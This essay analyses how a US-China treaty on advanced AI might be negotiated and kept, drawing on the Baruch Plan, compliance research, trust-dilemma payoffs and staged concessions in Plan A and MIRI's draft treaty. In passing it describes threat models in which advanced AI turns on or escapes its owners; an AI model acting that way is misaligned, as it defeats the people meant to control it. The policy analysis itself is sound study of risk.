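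Scher wants a comprehensive treaty, and he cites the ozone and nuclear treaties to show that governments have done most of the separate parts before, including inspections, limits on production and bans on certain research. A Baruch-style plan for AI could therefore borrow heavily from decades of incremental work. Scher does not take the older treaties as proof that a comprehensive one would be easy, and no government has yet accepted all the parts at once for a technology as valuable as AI.

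### Do states keep treaties because the treaties ask for little?

Many scholars have observed that states usually keep the agreements they sign, even without the threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues think this may be only because governments choose agreements that demand little of them. If so, the record is not evidence that governments could agree to demanding limits on AI and rely on one another to respect them.

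They explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music, so we can't learn much from a low rate of violations without knowing how difficult the obligations were.

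A simple model of two trading countries shows why difficulty matters. Without an agreement, each sets a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain even more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a larger cut requires the threat of heavier punishment. In an example from Downs and colleagues, threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. The largest sustainable cut is about 37 percent, and only if each country threatens to abandon cooperation for good after a single violation. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern holds wherever states are tempted to let others bear the burden.

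The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s is one real case of this pattern. It limited the major powers' warships and was exceptionally ambitious for its time, but cheating was widespread. The United States converted two ships into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size.

The Montreal Protocol also gives the argument some support. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that the 1987 text mostly recorded reductions that countries were ready to make anyway. Their finding is more convincing for the original halving than for the later ban. Even the ban may have been less demanding than it seems, because substitutes became available while governments were negotiating.

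Downs later looked for the pattern in fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no means of enforcement beyond non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific penalty or procedure. He and his colleagues scored each agreement on its depth, meaning how much behaviour had changed since it was signed, and on the strength of its enforcement. The two scores correlated at 0.74. This strong correlation does not show that enforcement caused the change, because states might add penalties to the agreements they already take most seriously. Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude" and recommends scepticism about the results.

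The orchestra argument of 1996 was a reply to scholars who think that governments keep agreements mainly through good management. Chayes and Chayes made the case for this view in 1993. Their case does not depend on a high rate of compliance, which they say nobody can measure. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against the invasions. Their working assumption is that governments tend to comply, and they give several reasons. Governments have limited time and cannot keep recalculating whether each treaty still serves their interests. Officials follow rules by habit, and anyone inside a government who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do.

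On this view, most violations are not deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the required changes may take longer than the treaty allows. The remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each country is doing. Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work.

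Their most useful answer to the orchestra argument is that governments discover and sometimes change their interests while negotiating a treaty. Before the Vienna Convention, at least nine American departments and agencies had to approve the US position, and a process like that can make officials consider long-term interests they neglect in daily politics. If so, even when a treaty requires only what states are willing to do, negotiating it may have helped make them willing, and a shallow first agreement can prepare them for a deeper one.

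Downs and colleagues accept part of this, writing that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they object that governments do not know how to produce such changes when they need them, whereas they know at least something about enforcement.

The two sides even disagree about why rules on oil pollution from tankers eventually worked. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships released from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 the governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors could easily check, and nearly all owners installed them. Believers in management credit transparency. Their critics reply that a port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that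 a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Both explanations seem right, since detention would have been little use if inspectors could not tell which ships were breaking the rules. The case is also encouraging for proposals to regulate AI chips, which inspectors can count.

For AI, the orchestra argument is strongest against the deepest proposals. A halt like the one in MIRI's draft would stop some of the world's most valuable companies from doing their main work. States' good record of keeping modest treaties is weak evidence that they would keep one this demanding.

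### Whether to start with a few states or with everyone

States taking an incremental approach also have to decide who joins first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that organisations which begin with a small, committed group and admit others later can reach deeper cooperation than those which include everyone from the start.

Gilligan explains the reasoning with an example of eleven states that share a polluted sea, ranked from the one that wants the strictest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven join and choose one limit by simple majority, they adopt the limit preferred by the sixth state, which is in the middle. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the third state's preferred limit, which is much stricter. The founders can then admit other states as those states become willing to accept strict rules.

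But Gilligan shows that this depends on every member having the same limit. If limits can differ, adding a reluctant state does not force the others to relax theirs. In his example, four states would each produce one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would produce two, for a total of six. A treaty among the first four lowers the total to about 3.5. Including the fifth on easier terms lowers it to about 2.2, because the fifth makes some cuts and the others can cut more in exchange. The model assumes that every invited state must accept before any treaty takes effect. Without this rule, the fifth state would rather stay out and enjoy the cleaner water without cutting its own pollution.

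Environmental treaties often set different limits for different countries. Such limits are harder to use against superintelligence, because one developer anywhere might endanger everyone. If one country may train models far above the ceiling that binds the rest, the others gain little safety by holding back. A cap on training compute is therefore more like a shared currency, which Gilligan gives as an example of a policy that has to be the same for all members. The argument for starting small thus applies more strongly to compute than to pollution.

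The usual objection to starting small is that states outside the agreement can undo the work of those inside. That risk depends on how much the founders control. The 29 states that brought the Montreal Protocol into force were a small minority of the world's countries, but together with the European Community they used most of the world's CFCs. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would start from a similar position, because it would cover the leading developers and could limit what outsiders can build by restricting their supply of chips.

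## Why declaring a solution does not make it effective

An AI agreement between the United States and China might cover nearly everything that matters, but both governments would still have to want it. People who draft such agreements tend to write much less about why each government would sign than about what happens after signing, such as what the limits are, who inspects and where the chips go.

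Solution by fiat means declaring the desired end state binding without a bargain that makes each party want to reach it and stay in it. The argument against it has four premises:

1. No authority stands above the great powers.
2. A plan therefore binds only the states that consent to it.
3. A state consents only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside.
4. A comprehensive plan asks most of the states that have most to lose.

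If all four are true, a comprehensive agreement may still be possible, but specifying the end state is not enough. Its advocates also have to do the hard part, which is negotiating the bargain.

### Who has to consent

Few people dispute that no higher authority governs the great powers. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but each of its five permanent members can veto them, so the Council cannot bind any of those five against their will. The Allies dictated terms to Germany and Japan in 1945 after defeating them, but nobody can impose terms that way on two countries with nuclear weapons.

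*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts this. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, had compared Plan A to central planning. The response says that the lack of a world regulator is a constraint the plan has to work within, and that the proposed deal would not create one.

The consent of weaker states matters less. The United States and China could together ration advanced chips to most of the world, so a small country might have to follow rules it never accepted. But in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks Plan A underestimates the rest of the world. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have leverage and would want security guarantees, technology or exemptions in return for their help.

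Canada might also object. *Plan A* suggests that China build data centres there and that the United States build some in Mongolia, so that each government could easily seize the other's if the deal collapsed. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who cannot see Canadian voters agreeing to this, especially if they are told that their country is a soft target for the United States. Zvi himself does not expect getting Canada to agree to be an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out.

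A declaration comes closest to being enough at home, where a government can give orders, but even there it has limits. Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." An American president needs the Senate's consent for a formal treaty and money from Congress, and private companies can challenge the president's orders in court.

He also argues that fear does not give governments abilities they lack. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but much less ability to command its industry. Plan A requires each country to acquire the other's strengths within a few years.

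### Whether states would rather race

Much of the pessimism about AI treaties comes from a belief that every state will always do better outside them. On this view, if one country races while its rivals hold back, it wins everything and they lose everything, so every country races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think this game is the wrong model. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, even the winner of the race would be in serious danger.

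One danger is war. A rival that saw the leader's advantage coming might attack the leader's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The rival might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

The winner could also lose control of its AI, since a system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to give anyone such an advantage, and that would leave the least time to work out how to control it.

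Even if people kept control of the AI, a few of them in one company or one part of the government would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. Americans who want to race to protect democracy could lose it to this concentration of power.

If these dangers are serious enough, each state would rather hold back with the other than race alone, but it would still race if it expected the other to. This is a trust dilemma, in which the outcome is stable if both states hold back or if both race. An agreement to hold back could then be self-enforcing, meaning that each party would rather keep it than break it and face the others' response.

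A simple example with invented numbers shows how much trust this takes. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 7 |
| **United States races** | United States 7, China 0 | 3 each |

Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 6 and racing 5.4, so the United States should hold back. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 4 and racing 4.6, so it should race.

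Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 7. Racing is then worth 3 + 9*p*, which is more than 10*p* at every level of trust. Even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would get 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and trust cannot solve it. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a penalty for racing.

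Katzke and Futerman use more hopeful numbers: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 if both race. With these, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that the other will. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but their argument only works if it goes to the racer.)

They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect, because less trust is needed as the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is correct only if the value of racing alone stays the same. The gap is 7 in both versions of the invented example, yet 50 percent trust is enough in one and no amount is enough in the other. The most important factor is whether a government believes that winning the race would leave it worse off than if nobody had raced.

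Another example suggests that a government confident it can control its AI would be hard to persuade to stop. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 percent risk. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. So the amount of trust a government needs depends heavily on how much it fears losing control of its own AI.

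Whether a declared solution works also depends on what people believe about the other side, often without much evidence. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America must slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who tell him this add that they are not experts on China. In a trust dilemma, such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both race.

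A declaration could help by changing what each side expects of the other. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day in 1967, and once drivers expected one another to switch, nobody had a reason to stay on the left. An announcement by the American and Chinese presidents might work similarly.

But the comparison with driving is limited, because a driver who announced a switch and stayed on the left would have crashed. A state that promises restraint and then races gets a payoff of 7 if the other side believes it, but only 3 if the other side races too. Even a government that means to cheat therefore has a reason to promise restraint, so its promise is little evidence that it will comply. Katzke and Futerman count a public promise as a weak form of commitment and look instead to ways of checking compliance to build trust.

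### How fear changes what governments will accept

A comprehensive plan for AI would require more from the United States and its leading companies than from anyone else. This does not rule it out, since fear of the bomb led the United States to offer to give up its nuclear monopoly in 1946, about ten months after Hiroshima. The distribution of power alone would not have suggested that outcome.

Much of the support for the Baruch Plan was tactical, however. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that Washington was soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. Britain voted for the plan and built a bomb anyway. A government risks little by supporting a radical plan that it expects the other side to refuse, and it gets credit for having tried.

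Official support for an AI deal is weak evidence of commitment until a government gives up something it values. For example, Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but China's own record of the meeting adds little detail.

Fear can also lead to outcomes other than an agreement, such as George Eliot's proposed atomic ultimatum of 1949. When Kokotajlo and colleagues announced Plan A, one reader commented that a US government worried enough to make a deal with China might simply take over the AI companies. The reader thought this would win more votes than any other policy because so many people dislike those companies.

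A better reason to think that the leading country might accept restraint is that advanced AI may endanger the country that owns it more than nuclear weapons do. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, explained that nuclear weapons are not very dangerous to their owner and that a president cannot use them to become a dictator. By contrast, he thinks that advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on their owners under current conditions, and that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic power struggles.

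If he is right, the leader has the most to lose from an agreement, but also a great deal to lose without one. In 1946 the United States was giving up a weapon that mainly threatened other people, whereas a government that slowed its own AI companies would also be protecting itself. But the government would have to believe this, and the companies that would profit most from continuing have good reason to tell it otherwise.

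### The dispute over AI 2040

Critics of *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, have argued mostly about its feasibility, the chance that the necessary states will accept an agreement and put it into operation. The scenario deliberately leaves out part of this question. Kokotajlo told a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". According to *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they naturally would and try to thwart America when that suits them.

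Friedman objects that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. This is partly fair, but Kokotajlo and colleagues present only what happens after the deal as a prediction. A scenario like this can show whether a deal would work once it existed, and it can expose contradictions in the design. It cannot show that anyone would agree to the deal, although Kokotajlo and colleagues also make a modest claim about that when they call the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

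Friedman's main criticism is that Plan A mistakes technical clarity for political feasibility. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still have to agree on who keeps the lead, who sees the newest research, who sets the limits, who inspects sites with links to the military and how to divide the gains. Plan A would give China the algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these terms are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections cannot produce an agreement if no terms are acceptable to both governments.

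Several people whose reactions Zvi collected similarly think that China will not agree to stay behind and that America will insist on staying ahead. Zvi accepts that, if they are right, there is probably no deal that both countries would prefer to having none, unless America got a lot in return for accepting equality. He is still hopeful because peace treaties have often included concessions that looked impossible until both sides signed, and because a deal on very powerful AI would offer large gains to share.

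Governments have signed some treaties that once looked impossible, but we hear less about the ones they didn't sign. The concessions in the Baruch Plan also looked impossible, and no one made them. Zvi's other example is the pandemic of 2020, when governments closed much of their economies and handed out trillions of dollars, which hardly anyone had expected that January. It shows how quickly fear can change politics. But those governments were giving orders to their own citizens and didn't need a rival's consent.

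Krier also called the plan politically naive and asked why China would agree. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the status quo is terrible for China, and that its leaders will realise this as AIs improve and the United States stays ahead. Friedman thinks this kind of reasoning treats a disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under a system that exposes their research and limits their military.

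The reply also explains only why China would sign, not why the United States would. The further China falls behind, the more it should want a deal, but the less the United States has to fear from China. The United States would have to sign mainly out of fear of AI itself, or of what a few powerful people might do with it at home. In the invented example, American leaders would have to believe that winning the race is worth 7 rather than 12.

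Kokotajlo doubts that Plan A would look much like a treaty. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he compares it to American and Soviet cooperation during the Second World War, when the two governments' staffs were in constant contact even though the Soviet Union was spying on the American bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side phoning one another to plan what to do next.

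This answers some of Friedman's criticism, because the two governments could settle many of the details as they went along. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, and they fell out soon after defeating it. To cooperate in the same way, both governments would have to fear AI about as much as the allies feared Germany, ideally before AI caused comparable damage.

The AI Futures Project also says that events would never follow its plan exactly, just as the Normandy landings did not go exactly to plan. The day after publishing the plan, the group invited more research on whether it is feasible and desirable. The group is willing to give up large parts of the plan, including the demand that companies publish almost all their research. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this demand "a very tall order" in *total research transparency would be nice*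 and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

In the discussion below the reply to Krier, one of the plan's authors agrees that full openness is harder to achieve and says that the plan does not depend on it. Not requiring full openness makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it also takes away some of what China would gain, since open research is how Chinese companies were going to catch up. The authors can adjust the terms, but each time they must again find a division that suits both sides.

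None of them expects the plan to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". When Kokotajlo appeared on the Lawfare podcast in August 2026, the host said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent after an incident involving an OpenAI model and the AI company Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo did not correct him. These figures are all second-hand. They may differ because Rodriguez and Cox's range includes similar plans, or because the authors changed their minds over the summer.

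A plan with a small chance of success can still be worth pursuing if the alternatives are bad enough, and the authors think they are. *Introducing Plan A* presents its scenario as a minimum standard, and says people should ask whether other proposals lead to an outcome at least as good. This is a reasonable use for an unlikely plan, as long as its supporters don't neglect the alternatives.

Alexander (2026), who helped to write Plan A, thinks people in AI safety were right to become more hopeful about a global pause after 2023. But in *Against SURA* he complains that some of them would now give up the main fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or for none. In that fallback, the companies most concerned about safety keep a lead of a few months and use it to make their AI safe.

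### Whether smaller steps avoid the problem

Kokotajlo has moved towards a more gradual approach. In the scenario, hardly anything important happens until the United States and China make their deal, and he told Lawfare that this may have been a mistake. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also expects this to slow China somewhat, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. The United States would risk conceding first, but its government has the authority to regulate American companies.

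Friedman wants to begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and reversible concessions. The United States and China might notify each other of certain activities, set up crisis hotlines, jointly test models for specific catastrophic abilities and keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States might relax some export controls in return for Chinese commitments. He would treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint.

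The argument against solution by fiat also applies to these measures. Nobody can impose a hotline on China, and each government will still ask what it gains. Relaxing export controls would also reopen, on a smaller scale, the dispute over who keeps the lead.

Smaller steps limit the damage from misplaced trust, although they don't reduce how much trust is needed. Take the first version of the invented example, in which racing alone is worth 7, and shrink the agreement so that every gain or loss compared with an open race is a tenth of what it was. If both sides keep the agreement, each gets 3.7. If only one side cheats, it gets 3.4 and the other gets 2.7. Without an agreement, both still get 3. The necessary trust is still 50 percent because the gains and losses have shrunk together, but a government that trusts the wrong partner now loses 0.3 instead of 3. It can survive the mistake, learn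 from it and refuse the next step.

Negotiators can also look for steps where cheating does the victim little harm. If the loss from being cheated is 0.1 instead of 0.3, 25 percent trust is enough. The Partial Test Ban Treaty was such a step, because a side that caught the other cheating could resume testing.

A government that would rather race alone still gains by cheating. If winning is worth 12, cheating on the one-tenth agreement brings 3.9 and keeping it brings 3.7. Such a government would need another reason to keep its word, perhaps the fear of losing later agreements. That threat can be weaker when the step is small, because there is less to gain by cheating.

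Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has suggested a deal between people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. In remarks that Zvi reproduces, he proposes that they agree in advance on some warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic. If enough of these appeared within a set time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this, because sceptics expect the signs not to appear and worried people expect that they will.

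Buterin was thinking of the two camps in the public debate, but governments with different views of AI could make the same trade, each expecting to come out ahead. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have already ignored many warning signs they once considered obvious.

Even a successful series of small agreements would leave the hardest one until last. The United States gives up little by agreeing to a hotline, because it and China can both keep racing. A common limit on how capable AI may become would end the American lead, whenever the two countries agreed to it. In negotiating that limit, American leaders would face much the same choice that a comprehensive plan would have given them at the start, though they would know more about how well China keeps its agreements.

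## The order of concessions

If the hardest concession comes last, the side that owes it may already have most of what it wanted and little reason to finish. Comprehensive plans have the same problem, because no country can dismantle an arms programme or hand over its chips instantly.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal both sides want fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once its position has improved. James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that nobody enforces the settlement. A state that expects to be stronger in five years cannot credibly promise not to demand new terms then, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

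A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because losing them would have made his next demand harder to resist, and the two countries went to war.

In any transition to international control, a country that reveals its secret sites becomes easier to attack, and one that gives up its weapons becomes easier to threaten. Two governments that both prefer restraint to racing can still fail to agree on who should become vulnerable first.

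### The dispute over stages in 1945 and 1946

Vannevar Bush proposed the first staged plan in November 1945. In the first stage, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information and scientists would have free access to basic research. In the second, the UN would set up inspections while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the third stage.

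Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that turned this into official policy in December. They kept the stages but made what Zaidi and Dafoe call a crucial change: the next stage could begin before the previous one was complete. The United States could no longer delay its concessions by calling an earlier stage unfinished, and it might have had to share secrets before the inspections worked. Secretary of State Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the proposal he presented in Moscow that month. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

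Bush's second stage was at least an exchange. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have given nothing comparable at that point and would have disarmed only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted to know about the Soviet programme and then abandoned the process, losing little. At the same time, Baruch was publicly demanding an end to the Soviet veto.

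Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made this objection in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at once, and would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

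The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* also focused on the stages in its first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the United States could keep making bombs for most of the transition. The question was fair, because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch based his plan, had not specified when production would stop or whether existing bombs would be handed to the UN or scrapped. A slow transition could therefore have left the United States with more bombs than it had at the start.

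The Americans also had reason to worry, because under Gromyko's alternative they would have destroyed their bombs first and relied on the Soviet Union to accept controls later. But destroying the bombs would probably have been easier to reverse than sharing know-how, as Bush wanted to do in the second stage, because the United States could never have taken the know-how back. It had only about seven bombs in January 1946, and with its factories intact it could have built more.

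### Dividing the exchange

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two parties who do not trust each other with a large payment can each pay in small instalments and stop as soon as the other does. Neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and the prospect of receiving the rest gives both a reason to continue.

Suppose each side gives up something it values at 60 and receives something it values at 100, for a net gain of 40. If they make the whole exchange at once, a side that secretly holds back still receives 100 and keeps the 60. It will keep its word only if by cheating it would later lose more than 60 in continuing value from the relationship, which might come from trade, other agreements or a good reputation.

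If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, each side gives up 6 and receives 10 at each step. Cheating saves only 6, and the other side stops when it notices. A continuing value above 6 is therefore enough to keep both sides to the whole deal, and an honest side whose partner cheats loses 6 instead of 60.

For most of the exchange, the remaining steps alone provide this value, because each is worth 4 to a side that stays in.

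| When a side cheats | Saved by cheating | Lost from later steps | Value needed from outside the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange | 60 | 0 | More than 60 |
| Step 1 of 10 | 6 | 36 | None |
| Step 8 of 10 | 6 | 8 | None |
| Step 9 of 10 | 6 | 4 | More than 2 |
| Step 10 of 10 | 6 | 0 | More than 6 |

A side that cheats at the tenth step has no later steps to lose. If the relationship has no value outside the deal, each side will expect the other to cheat then. That leaves nothing to lose by cheating at the ninth step either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither side gives anything even at the first. The rows marked "none" are therefore correct only if something keeps both sides from cheating at the last step. Dividing the deal into a hundred steps would reduce the value needed at the end to 0.6, but not to zero.

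The exchange is easier to sustain if nobody knows which step will be the last. If there is always a 60 percent chance of another step, a side can expect an average of 1.5 more steps. These are worth 6 to it, the same as what it would save by cheating. With any higher chance, the exchange can hold without outside value. This favours incremental agreements, which have no planned end. A comprehensive plan can instead get continuing value from the safety both sides enjoy after the last concession, as long as cheating would end that safety.

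A small agreement standing alone needs just as much trust as a larger one. But in a series like the one in the example, a side that cheats also gives up the gains from every later step. This depends on each side noticing that the other has cheated before it hands over the next instalment.

### When small steps are not enough

Governments could divide much of an AI agreement into small parts. For example, they could register chips in batches or change a limit on training compute a little at a time. A trained model is harder to divide because half its weights would be of little use, while anyone who obtains a full copy has the whole model and can make more copies.

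The position of such an indivisible concession in the sequence affects how much outside value is needed to deter cheating. Suppose that half of the exchange above happens in one piece, in which each side gives up 30 and receives 50, and the rest happens in small steps. If the large piece comes last, a side that cheats keeps 30 and loses nothing inside the deal, so the outside value must be above 30. If it comes first, a cheat also loses the later steps, which are worth 20, so an outside value above 10 is enough.

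This suggests that both sides should make large concessions early, while they still have much to gain, but only if they do so at the same time. The Baruch Plan of 1946 instead put the main Soviet concession first and the main American one last.

Small steps also do little to protect a country that gives away knowledge. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected poisoning problem in the American reactors, and General Groves removed the passage from the second. Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the omission. Zaidi and Dafoe think this may have helped the Soviet programme, and the United States got nothing in return.

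Algorithms are similar, since a government can stop publishing new ones but cannot make its rivals forget the old ones. It can still limit how much it reveals. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* gives one Plan A author's rough personal estimates of how much of all progress in AI capabilities secret projects could use: about 38 percent if companies published their research, 24 percent if selected auditors worked in isolation and released only agreed safety information, and 7 percent if almost nothing got out.

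The most serious difficulty arises when AI capability can grow so fast that one broken step decides who wins. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs. Plan A holds back software while the world keeps building chips, so total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it might take less than a day.

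Plan A would also give a defector a stock of banned methods, because companies publish their new algorithms before governments decide which are too dangerous to run. A project that broke the rules could use all the banned ones at once. Forethought thinks that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. Fear of this could tempt other countries to cheat first.

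Dividing the exchange into steps cannot solve this, because the gain from cheating no longer depends on the size of the step. A party that cheats at step five might win something worth far more than the entire deal, rather than just saving 6, and the victim might never get the chance to withhold step six.

How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought accepts that a faster explosion makes little difference to someone who already expects one to kill everybody. The extra speed matters much more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

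### Who takes the early risk

MIRI's draft treaty comes with a possible six-stage route, which Scher and colleagues call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". It starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. In the second stage, the two governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They disclose what each system is for, what hardware it uses and where the data centres are, but not the weights or algorithms.

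In the third stage they negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are being used. The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then, if that works, building it.

The early stages would expose both countries in different ways. China would have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips, which Scher and colleagues put at between 100,000 and one million Nvidia H100s. These hidden chips are a modern version of Wallace's second card. China would also have to accept that American companies could keep racing during the first three stages. *Pravda* made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, that it let the United States keep making bombs. The United States would have more data centres to disclose, but it would keep its lead and its most valuable knowledge.

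In the fourth stage, governments bring the chips under monitoring in order of size.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time needed for a training run of 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach the level at which the draft bans training. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, however, could finish a banned run in less than two and a half days and would have until Day 10. But no single cluster below 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP before its deadline, even at full speed. The schedule therefore keeps the gain from cheating small at each step, somewhat like the ten-step exchange.

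This applies only to the smaller clusters, though. Most AI chips are in a few very large facilities, so most of the concession comes on the first day. If both countries admit inspectors that day, neither has to go first. Until then, either could back out and lose little except the secrets it had disclosed.

Some Americans think the United States would still carry the risk after that day. NIPP (2026), an American national security think tank, argues that American companies would mostly obey any new rules because the courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its side did not. Since China is behind, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

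NIPP's argument is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it is less persuasive against a plan that puts inspectors in China's main data centres on Day 1. It is stronger against the early declarations, which neither side could fully check.

Plan A also starts with chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments bring nearly all of them under joint audit before they begin raising the shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They raise it together in small steps, which is close to what Schelling recommended.

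However, they would have to agree on every rise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes monitoring in detail but has no procedures for making decisions.

Helping others catch up is a more one-sided concession. Kokotajlo and colleagues want dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier with the help of published research. China would publish too, but the United States, which is ahead, would give away more than it learned. If the deal then collapsed, the United States could not take this knowledge back.

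Plan A is meant to make the hardware concessions reversible. Each country would keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal, and the newer data centres would be destroyed if the deal ended. According to Forethought, China would have 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35 percent, but China would hold 8 percent of the reserves and the United States 80 percent. If the deal collapsed, China's computing power would therefore fall from more than half of the American level to a tenth of it.

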